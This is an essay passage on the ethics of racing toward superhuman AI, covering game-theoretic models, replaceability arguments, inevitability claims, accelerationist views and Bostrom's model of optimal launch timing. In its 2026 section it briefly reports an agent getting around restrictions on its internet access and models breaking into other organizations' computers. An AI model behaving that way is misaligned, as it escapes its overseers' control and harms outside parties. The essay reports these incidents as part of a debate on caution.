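In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would need a penalty as well as verification. Even if North knew for certain that South was going slowly, it would gain 7 units by going fast. To deter this, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 7. A fine of 20 units would work if inspectors caught half of all cheats, since the expected fine would be 10, but not if they caught only a quarter, since it would then be 5. Retaliation could take the place of a fine. If South could see North speeding up and quickly did the same, North would be choosing between 43 units for going slowly and not much more than 22 for going fast.

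Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but they would find it harder to notice that a company had discovered a better algorithm for its existing chips.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

A company in North's position may argue that holding back is pointless because someone else will build the machine. Its employees can make the same argument about their jobs. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Glover (2003) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down.

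This replaceability argument would excuse a great deal. As Glover points out, there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. But he also thinks that people who judge acts by their consequences, as he does, will find the argument hard to answer.

He doesn't think it helps to ask, "What if everyone did that?" The philosopher David Lyons had argued that the question is fair only if "that" includes everything relevant about the act. Here, "that" would mean taking a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take. If everyone did that, the same amount of research would get done, so asking about everyone leads to the same answer as asking about one scientist.

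Glover thinks side effects are more likely to provide an answer. The scientist could instead do something useful that his replacement might not have done. His refusal might also influence his colleagues, whereas a disappointed applicant would only complain about the shortage of jobs. And he could campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover is also sceptical of taking the job in order to work as slowly as possible, because someone who deceives his employer every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

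An engineer with an offer from an AI company could use all these reasons. But Glover admits they aren't always decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do more good by accepting the job.

People sometimes confuse this argument with the claim that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers that claim with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Before the next raid they begin to have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice what any one bandit has taken, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's share of the harm as a fraction, not as zero. Likewise, if a thousand engineers together make the Singularity come three years sooner, each is responsible for about one day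 of that.

Kagan (2011) describes a harder case, in which the results are bad if enough people act, but no individual's act seems to make a difference, whatever the others do. Even then, there may be a threshold number of acts at which the results get worse. If one act in a thousand does 1,000 units of harm and nobody knows which, each act does one unit of harm on average.

### How replaceable are people?

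*Which ethical careers make a difference* (Todd, 2012) examines what Todd calls the Simple Analysis, which compares what you would do in a job with what your replacement would do. He objects that it leaves out where the replacement comes from. If Maya turns down a job at an AI company, Ben may leave a hospital to take it, and Carla may leave a bank to replace Ben. The full effect of Maya's decision includes every step in this chain. She may have made little difference to the AI company and quite a lot to the hospital.

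Some AI researchers are hard to replace. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) mentions one who turned down a billion dollars from Meta and accepted only when the company reportedly offered half a billion more. Companies don't pay that much for someone if the next candidate is nearly as good. Most employees are easier to replace, but few are likely to be perfectly replaceable.

Companies often make a more ambitious version of the argument. They say that since someone will build superintelligence, it had better be someone careful. According to Borretti, executives who think it is inevitable and coming soon conclude that they must build it first and build it right. The argument could be correct, but it ignores how an extra competitor affects the race.

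Suppose the chance of a disaster is 30 per cent if a careless company wins the race and 20 per cent if a careful one does. If the careful company enters with an even chance of winning, the average risk falls from 30 to 25 per cent. But its entry may also make everyone hurry. If that adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk, the careful company has made a disaster more likely by entering.

### Consequences and responsibility

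At most, the replaceability argument shows that an act makes no difference to what happens. People who use it often want to conclude that they aren't responsible either, which doesn't follow. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, nobody would be responsible for his murder. For the same reason, North and South can't both escape blame for a race by each saying that the other would have raced anyway.

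Some people also think their own part in a bad outcome matters, not just whether it happens. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture, which urged ordinary people to take no part in lies even if they couldn't stop lies from ruling the world.

Glover thinks this principle can be self-indulgent. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. If he refuses, he avoids killing anyone, but the soldiers shoot all twenty. Williams replied that someone who treats his moral feelings as mere unpleasant experiences loses his integrity. Glover answers that people can examine such feelings and sensibly set some of them aside, as an atheist might do with guilt about missing church.

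Glover's criticism is powerful when nineteen people die because someone refused, but it is much weaker when refusing makes no difference. If an engineer's refusal won't change what her company builds, nobody else is worse off because she kept her hands clean. The more replaceable she is, the less good or harm her refusal does. So an engineer who believes she is completely replaceable can't conclude from this that she ought to take the job, though she might have other reasons to take it, such as the salary.

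Glover thinks that a person who doesn't help push a car is unfair to the others, who have to push harder, but that a person who doesn't vote burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the paper, gives the reply that unfairness may be bad even if it burdens nobody. The disagreement doesn't matter much for North and South, because a company that goes fast while its rival holds back reduces the rival's expected payoff from 43 units to 8, which is unfair even by Glover's stricter test.

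### Is the course of AI already fixed?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil make one of the strongest recent claims of inevitability in *The future of AI is already written* (6 October 2025). They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say barriers can only delay it. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever we choose now, so the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. Full automation isn't quite the Singularity, but machines that could do every job could also do AI research.

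Much of Barnett and colleagues' evidence comes from simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues add that the computing power to train the language model GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it only two years later. They also mention that the Aztecs and the Spanish developed separately for over ten thousand years and both ended up with irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies.

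Drago replies that societies often fail to invent or use things that would help them. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of people a year.

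These examples show that inventions don't always come soon after they become possible, but they are consistent with useful inventions coming eventually, since everyone now has wheels and penicillin. Still, when the Spanish reached Mexico, they had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. If two societies can differ that much and still count as having followed roughly the same course, people can decide a great deal within that course.

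Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, Héroult's process would still have made it cheap. But this is little evidence of what would happen if everybody held back, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, and both stood to make money from a solution. It therefore supports the claim that AI is unavoidable for each developer, but not for all of them together.

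Barnett and colleagues have better evidence for the stronger claim in cases where governments did try to stop a technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people can give up a technology that has good substitutes, like nuclear power, or one whose benefits come slowly, like human cloning, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

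Drago objects that this can't be tested, because any technology that people give up can be dismissed as not decisive enough. That is a little unfair, since we could judge a technology's advantages beforehand. Nuclear weapons are a reasonable test, and Barnett and colleagues use them as an example. The weapons' military advantage was obvious by 1945, but some countries that wanted them, such as Sweden and Switzerland, never built them. A singularity, though, might need only one country to build superintelligence.

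The British and American restrictions failed because smugglers could carry drawings and anyone could copy encryption software. People can copy a trained AI model too, but they can't train a better one without enormous numbers of chips. Each restriction was also one government's attempt to stop everyone else, rather than joint restraint.

Another problem is that the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable". If engineers can speed up full automation by joining Mechanize, they can delay it by staying away. The company can't consistently tell them that joining will affect the date but refusing won't. Barnett and colleagues do accept that delay may be possible. They object to it because they think automation will be good for us, which is a different argument from saying it is inevitable.

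Drago goes too far in the other direction and repeats the lazy argument when he says that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable don't need to do anything for it. But he is probably right that Mechanize finds it easier to recruit people who believe the outcome is settled.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Companies in the assurance game can make a prediction true by believing it, whereas MacIntyre's pig farmers could have made one false that way. Suppose the payoffs stay the same and only the companies' beliefs differ. If North and South each think there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will go slowly, both will go fast, and each will conclude that it was right to be suspicious. If each puts the chance at 50 per cent, both will go slowly, and each will find that its trust was justified.

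Fisher and Severini describe something like this in the real world. People who believe that AI will transform society also tend to believe that whoever develops it first will have a great advantage, which puts them under pressure to compete. Their investment brings the technology closer and makes the belief more plausible to everyone else. Glover calls this kind of process a spiral. In his example, people start to sell a currency, which lowers confidence in it, so more people sell.

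Replaceability can spread in the same way. If a thousand engineers each decide that refusing a job is pointless because somebody else will take it, all of them will apply, and each really will be replaceable.

Borretti thinks the belief in inevitability also affects people who work on AI safety. If they are certain that superintelligence is coming, they will look for a way to make it go well, and if they can't find one, they will assume they haven't looked hard enough rather than seriously consider trying to prevent it. He exaggerates, since some people in the field do campaign for a halt. But if people dismiss prevention because they think it's impossible, they won't try it, even if it would have worked.

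Optimism alone won't prevent a race in the prisoner's dilemma, because both companies go fast whatever they expect. In the assurance game, trust can be a mistake. If North goes slowly and South goes fast, North gets −16, the worst result in the table.

### Restraint in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that expected its rivals to go fast would do this in either game.

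Yet within months, companies were pausing on their own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training in August and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI halted more training after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

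These pauses show that companies can sometimes slow down despite competition, but they are weak evidence of joint restraint. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers, so each had its own reasons to pause. Their rivals didn't necessarily pause with them. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September.

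Some also proposed slowing down together. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

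It is hard to tell from such statements which game the companies are in. A company in an assurance game would sincerely call for everyone to slow down. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint slowdown to a race, so it would have the same reason to call for one, even if it intended to cheat. The evaluators are more informative than the endorsements because they could let rivals check what a company is doing.

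Governments have so far added little enforcement. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It might help companies that want to hold back and only need to trust each other, but it wouldn't stop a company that gained by cheating. Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI.

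Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that America and China would also hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Neither measure limits what anyone can build. But if each government would hold back provided the other did, they don't need complete trust to begin. Talking is one way for each to find out how worried the other is.

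## The ethical case for promoting the Singularity

Some people who expect a race to superhuman machines want the machines as soon as possible, and they give moral reasons for hurrying.

If the Singularity is certain to come, promoting it can only make it come sooner. Suppose it would arrive in 2050, and a programmer's work brings it forward to 2049. Her contribution is the difference between a history in which it starts in 2049 and one in which it starts in 2050. She may feel that she has helped to give humanity everything that follows, perhaps millions of years of it, but all of that would have come without her work.

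In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about progress in general. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first people to plant crops in any one of them probably only hastened a change that would have happened without them. Ord uses the term "advancement" for a change that makes the whole course of history happen earlier.

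A promoter could claim more credit if the Singularity were avoidable. If it had a 90 per cent chance of ever happening and her work raised that chance to 91 per cent, she could take credit for a hundredth of everything that followed. But she can't call the Singularity inevitable and also take credit for its happening at all.

The case for hastening it rests on one or more of these premises:

1. The Singularity would save people who will otherwise die before it comes.
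2. Every year of delay forgoes a vast number of worthwhile future lives.
3. Minds more intelligent than ours would be valuable in themselves.

Each of them could give a reason for speed without the other two.

### People who would otherwise die first

Kurzweil is the best-known proponent of the first premise. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 paper from Stellenbosch University, quotes his prediction that ageing and illness will be reversed, and that world hunger and poverty "will be solved". Yudkowsky also held the premise as a teenager. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he began in 1996, he complained that 150,000 people die every day and that none of this was necessary. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder.

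About 60 million people die each year. If the Singularity brought cures that reached half of those who would otherwise die, its arrival a year earlier would save about 30 million people. This benefit is no smaller if the Singularity is inevitable. If it arrived in 2049 instead of 2050, someone who would otherwise have died in 2049 would gain her whole future, whereas someone who would have lived to see 2050 anyway would gain only a year of better conditions.

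The argument also doesn't depend on the interests of anyone who doesn't exist yet. Philosophers call a view *person-affecting* if it counts only what happens to people who exist regardless of what we choose, and *impersonal* if it also counts the value of lives that might or might not come into existence. Saving 30 million people is good on either view. The argument does depend on the Singularity going well, and on haste not making a good outcome much less likely.

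### Astronomical waste

The second premise depends on an impersonal view. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much might be at stake. Stars are already giving off energy that an advanced civilization could use to support people living happy lives, and whatever they give off before anyone reaches them is lost.

He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. With technology that people have so far only sketched, the resources of each star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 10²⁹ fewer lives.

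Readers who doubt that a computer can contain a person can use Bostrom's more cautious figure. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and more than ten trillion lives would be lost with each second of delay.

Bostrom concludes that avoiding existential catastrophe matters more than hurrying, although these numbers seem to make hurrying more important than anything else anyone could do. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, and such a catastrophe could keep humanity from ever reaching the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, while no one can delay colonization by more than a few decades. If the stars will be usable for at least a billion years, adding one percentage point of existential risk does as much expected harm as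 a delay of ten million years.

Arriving one year earlier gains about a billionth of what is at stake, so it isn't worth raising the chance of failure by even two in a billion. Bostrom concludes that for a *utilitarian*, who wants as much total well-being as possible, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on an effective altruism website, the phrase now usually refers to the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing so badly, rather than from doing so late. The title of Bostrom's original paper can therefore mislead people into thinking that he was arguing for speed.

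His ranking doesn't require utilitarianism. It also holds if people value friendship, knowledge or good character, as long as more of these things is better and it doesn't matter much when they exist. It does require the view that something is lost when a possible life never begins. Many people reject this view because they think nobody is worse off for never having existed. But they can't then use the second premise to argue for speed, because the waste is a reason to hurry only if possible lives count. If those lives do count, they are a much stronger reason to be careful.

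On a person-affecting view the balance is closer. If nobody now alive lives to see the stars colonized, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom compares this with poverty, hunger and disease, which are terrible but don't outweigh everything else. He then argues that technological forecasts have been wrong so often that it would be overconfident to give some of us less than about a 1 per cent chance of living long enough. Those survivors might live for what felt like billions of years, and even a small chance of that could be worth a great deal.

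People who hold this view therefore have to weigh the risk of dying of old age before the Singularity against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks they should put some emphasis on speed, and in 2026 he published a paper on how long they should be willing to wait.

### When every stage of history comes a year sooner

Bostrom assumed that hastening progress would give us more time at the end, or at least more of the universe. Ord questions this in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), arguing that whether hastening progress is good depends on whether it also hastens the end of human history.

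Suppose humanity has 1,000 years left. For the first 100 years, each year is worth 1 unit. Then a good Singularity comes, and each of the remaining 900 years is worth 10. Now suppose someone makes every stage of this history arrive one year sooner.

| | Before the Singularity | After the Singularity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 × 1 = 100 | 900 × 10 = 9,000 | 9,100 |
| A year sooner, same end date | 99 × 1 = 99 | 901 × 10 = 9,010 | 9,109 |
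| A year sooner, end a year sooner too | 99 × 1 = 99 | 900 × 10 = 9,000 | 9,099 |

If the end date stays the same, humanity swaps one year like the present for an extra year like the last one, and gains 9 units. If the end moves too, it simply loses a year like the present. Ord's formulas for the two cases are:

- end date fixed: gain ≈ (value of a final year − value of a present year) × years gained
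- end date moves: gain ≈ −(value of a present year) × years gained

Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. You reach the best songs sooner, but you miss one good song and the rest of the album is unchanged.

The date of humanity's end would be fixed if the cause were the sun burning out, an asteroid or a supervolcano, but it would move if we caused the end ourselves by running out of resources, becoming paralyzed by bureaucracy or fighting a nuclear war. Ord also imagines a technology whose discovery is always followed by extinction. If superhuman machines were such a technology, promoting the Singularity would only make extinction come sooner.

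Nobody knows which kind of ending to expect, but speeding up progress can be worthwhile even if a fixed end date is unlikely. Let *p* be the chance that the end date is fixed. In the example, a year's advance is worth 9*p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1 units on average, which is positive if *p* is more than 10 per cent. The better the final years, the lower this threshold. Ord gives the same figure and calls this a promising way to rescue the expected value of progress. He says he isn't arguing against progress, but pointing out that its supporters have left out something that could reverse their conclusion.

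Even with a fixed end, the gain from arriving a year sooner is small compared with what is at risk. The 900 good years are worth 9,000 units, so lowering the chance of getting them by a tenth of a percentage point reduces the expected value by 9 units, which cancels the gain. If there were a million good years, arriving a year sooner would still add 9 units, but the same drop in probability would reduce the expected value by 10,000. Ord estimates that for a species with a million years ahead of it, a one-year advance is about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

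A promoter could reply that speed itself reduces risk, because some dangers depend on how long we remain in our present condition. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a war that ends civilization, and a good Singularity would prevent such wars, then reaching it a year sooner avoids 0.1 per cent of risk, worth about 9 more units in the example. In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a forum user answers Ord by citing a similar argument by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who think faster growth could get humanity through a dangerous period sooner.

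This is the best argument for speed on an impersonal view, but it depends on how dangerous waiting is and how much danger hurrying adds, and nobody knows either well. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below one in a thousand per century, so most of the danger of waiting comes from progress itself. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) accepts that slowing AI might let risks from other technologies build up, but still argues that advancing AI, unlike safety research, is not robustly good.

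Ord's comparison leaves the person-affecting case largely intact. People who might otherwise die before the Singularity have a good reason to want it sooner, just as a listener who has to leave a concert early has a good reason to skip a track.

### Minds more valuable than ours

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began as a movement on Twitter in 2022. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* describes its aim as accelerating technology, especially human-level AI, by any means necessary while preventing any one government or company from controlling it. The article, which is critical of the movement, distinguishes two groups within it. Optimists said that technology had always been good for us, so AI would be the best thing yet. Others admitted that machines would probably replace humanity but still wanted to accelerate AI.

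The optimists rely on the first premise, with the whole history of technology as their evidence. Those who accept replacement rely on the third. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the movement, wrote with a colleague that it had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence and life.

Palladium traces these ideas to Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s. Land thinks capitalism is already a kind of artificial intelligence, which runs on human brains for now and will replace them when something better is available. In 1994 he predicted that "nothing human makes it out of the near future." He also thinks that competition in nature and markets produces ever more intelligence, and that whatever falls behind deserves no special protection. Land called Palladium's writer a monkey socialist for telling him that the system ought to go on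 serving human purposes.

The third premise is partly right. If machines could love, be curious and enjoy their lives, it would be arbitrary to say their lives didn't matter just because they were made of silicon. Most parents hope their children will surpass them.

But intelligence doesn't guarantee any of this. Bostrom's definition, which the Stellenbosch paper quotes, leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. A machine that felt nothing might design excellent spacecraft and fill the galaxy with copies of itself, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. A conscious machine might care only about something pointless, or might be miserable. Winning a competition also doesn't show that the winner is valuable, as the evolutionary success of tapeworms illustrates.

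Daniel Faggella, who also expects minds beyond humanity, asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor". He uses the phrase to introduce his podcast, The Trajectory, which includes *Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape*, an interview with Ord. If only some successors would be worthy, people who care about successors have the same reason as Bostrom's utilitarians to prioritize getting the right kind over getting them soon. By these people's own standards, a galaxy full of machines without value would be an existential catastrophe.

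### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

The young Yudkowsky had an answer to this worry, which he later described and rejected. It went roughly like this:

1. If anything is really worth doing, a superintelligence will be clever enough to discover what it is, and will then do it.
2. If nothing is really worth doing, it doesn't matter what a superintelligence does.
3. So we can't go wrong by building one as soon as possible.

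If this argument worked, nobody would need to design the machine's motives. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) therefore set out the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to do it. Part of the plan was to start an AI industry using open-source methods.

Premise 1 confuses knowing what is good with wanting to do it. A skilled poisoner may know as much about health as a doctor. Premise 2 also has a gap. Human happiness matters even if nothing in the universe compels every possible mind to value it, and a machine that destroyed it would have done something terrible.

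Yudkowsky came to see this gradually. When he began to worry about friendliness, he treated it as a contingency plan, in case life had no meaning that a machine could discover. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he describes his younger self as fighting a rearguard action, finding new justifications for the same plan. He says he finally recognized his mistake when he understood the general idea of an *optimization process*, which is anything that steers events towards a narrow range of possible outcomes. Natural selection is one, and it produces eyes and parasites without caring about either. Once he thought of a superintelligence as a very powerful optimization process, he no longer had reason to expect it to aim at what is good.

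In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also from 2008, he recalls concluding in late 2002 that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have destroyed the world if it had worked at all. By 2023 he wanted to stop the whole enterprise. In his *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he argues that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take thirty years, and that a fatal mistake on the first attempt would leave nobody to learn from it.

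When Yudkowsky changed his mind about hurrying the Singularity, he still cared about the people who die every day and about the size of the future. He gave up only the belief that any superintelligence would be good enough, and without that belief, the same concerns became reasons for caution. His change of mind doesn't prove that hurrying is wrong, since people sometimes abandon good arguments.

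### Risks that nobody agreed to

If a company's haste makes a catastrophe more likely, everyone on Earth bears the risk, including billions of people who have never used the company's products and would have said no if asked. It seems wrong to save some people by gambling with the lives of others who haven't consented.

Promoters can answer that delay also has victims who haven't consented. They can add that we impose small risks on each other all the time. For example, governments let aircraft fly over houses without asking each householder's permission.

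However, aircraft very rarely fall on houses, and the people underneath can take flights themselves. They can also vote for the politicians who regulate airlines, whereas someone in Lagos has no vote on what a company in San Francisco builds. Many people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, so a death caused by a rushed machine counts for more than a death from old age that an earlier machine might have prevented. A utilitarian would reject this distinction, but would still have to count the much larger number of people a catastrophe would kill.

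It is also hard to argue that people *would* agree if they thought about it, because their interests differ. Suppose that a good Singularity would give everyone then alive another 1,000 years, and a bad one would kill them all. It can come now, with an 80 per cent chance of being good, or in 30 years, with a 90 per cent chance. An 85-year-old woman who expects to live six more years does far better if it comes now, since that gives her 800 years on average. A 20-year-old woman who is confident of reaching 50 can expect 930 years if it comes later and only 800 if it comes now. Both women's preferences are reasonable, and neither can consent for the other.

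The objection is weaker if the Singularity is unavoidable. Nobody can then offer the woman of 20 a life without that risk, and a company that hurries is responsible only for the danger its haste adds, just as promoters can take credit only for the benefits of an earlier arrival.

### Would superintelligence help us?

The Stellenbosch paper challenges the benefits themselves. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said we should build AI data centres at full speed because we will never meet our climate goals anyway. The hope is that superintelligence will then solve the climate problem, but the paper argues that we have no good reason to expect this.

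"Can an Inevitable Singularity Be Promoted, Delayed or Shaped?" points out that intelligence is a collection of different abilities rather than a single quantity. Bats and chimpanzees are each good at what they need to do, and a machine could surpass us in many respects and still lack the ability we were counting on. A machine that surpassed us in every respect might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to be useful. A more limited machine might come sooner but be unable to help.

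Climate change and poverty persist largely because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their own short-term interests, not because nobody has found a clever answer. A solution would have to be effective, affordable, quick and morally acceptable to everyone, and there may not be one. Measles deaths support the paper's point. A vaccine has existed since 1963, but the disease still kills around 100,000 people a year, mostly unvaccinated children.

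This is a good reply to Kurzweil on hunger and pollution, but a weaker one on ageing. Nobody has a cure for ageing to share, so the main obstacle there is missing knowledge. The paper is also too confident in places. Its doubts about whether AI can reach human level rest largely on criticisms of systems from 2023 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since. It also suggests that trying to build superintelligence could worsen climate change enough to cause human extinction, which goes far beyond what its argument about coordination supports.

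The paper is more persuasive about control. A machine that can find solutions we have missed needs the freedom to set some of its own goals, and it may choose goals that are bad for us. Restricting it to what we want will get harder as we rely on it for more of what we can't do ourselves. If that is right, hurrying to get the benefits is dangerous, because they come from the same abilities that make the machine hard to control.

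### From "it is coming" to "it is good"

Some accelerationists seem to treat the Singularity's inevitability as a reason to welcome it. In Palladium's account of Land, nature commands intelligence to increase, and opposing this would mean rebelling against capitalism, Western civilization and God. The writer suspects that people who say such things are playing "a tricky double game" by calling the outcome inevitable to demoralize anyone who might resist it.

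Whatever their motives, they are wrong to infer from the Singularity's inevitability that we should promote it. An epidemic may be unavoidable, but that is no reason to help it spread. Nature "commands" things, if at all, only in the sense that some things survive and others don't, and we can still ask whether the survivors are worth having.

The Palladium article makes the opposite mistake. It repeats the lazy argument by suggesting that if the gods have a plan you can't change, "maybe it's not your problem".

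Even if someone has shown separately that the Singularity is coming and that it will be good, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry it. A woman may be certain to inherit her grandmother's house and right to think she will be happy there, but that doesn't mean she should hasten her grandmother's death.

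## Whether delay is worth its cost, and for how long

About 170,000 people die every day, so even if a delay made the Singularity much safer, many people would die before it could help them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that these deaths matter little compared with the risk of losing the whole future, provided that possible future lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead considers only people who already exist and asks what launch date would be best for them.

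Bostrom compares people alive today to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation the patient will probably die within months, but the operation might kill him today. If a better surgeon is due to arrive, it may make sense to wait, though the disease could kill him first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the usual one with Russian roulette, because people who refuse to build superintelligence aren't safe either. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

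### Now or never

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. That is roughly the difference between the world's life expectancy, 73, and its median age, a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everybody dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching now lengthens the average life if:

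(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. The threshold is so high because the potential gain in years of life is so large. If superintelligence could give people only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would drop to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't help anyone who thinks the Singularity is inevitable decide whether to delay it or for how long. They are like a patient who is bound to have an operation sooner or later, and who needs to know how much safer it will be next month and how likely he is to survive until then.

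### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's second model is about timing. Before the launch, people die at a constant yearly rate *m₀*, which is 1/40. After a successful launch they die at a much lower rate *m₁*, which is 1/1,400. The risk *P* that a launch would kill everyone starts at some level and falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. The life expectancy of someone alive today, if the launch happens after *t* years, is:

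E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance of success and by 1,400 years.

A simple stopping rule follows from this. Suppose that *P* is falling at a rate *r*, so that it drops by about *rP* in the coming year. Waiting that year has three effects on a person's life expectancy:

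- It makes the launch safer, which is worth rP × 1,400 years.
- It exposes the person to a chance *m₀* of dying first and losing what the launch would have given, which costs m₀ × (1 − P) × 1,400 years.
- It provides one ordinary year of life, which is the same as m₁ × 1,400 years.

Dividing everything by 1,400 gives the rule:

wait while rP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe falls each year by more than the yearly death rate times the chance of success, minus the small yearly death rate after success.

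If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, it will be 45 per cent after one year and 40.5 per cent after two. Bostrom doesn't state the rule in this form, and the figures below come from applying it to his assumptions.

| Years waited | Risk at launch | Yearly fall in risk | Yearly cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.3 points | 1.2 points |
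| 5 | 30% | 3.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 9.4 | 19% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 15 | 10% | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

In the model, the best time to launch is after about nine and a half years. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch. There is still a 19 per cent chance that the launch kills the rest.

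The table of best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 9.4 years for this case, so the rule agrees with it. Some of its other entries are:

| Yearly progress on safety | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
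| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years in the cell for 1 per cent progress and a 95 per cent risk. This seems to be a slip, since Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.)

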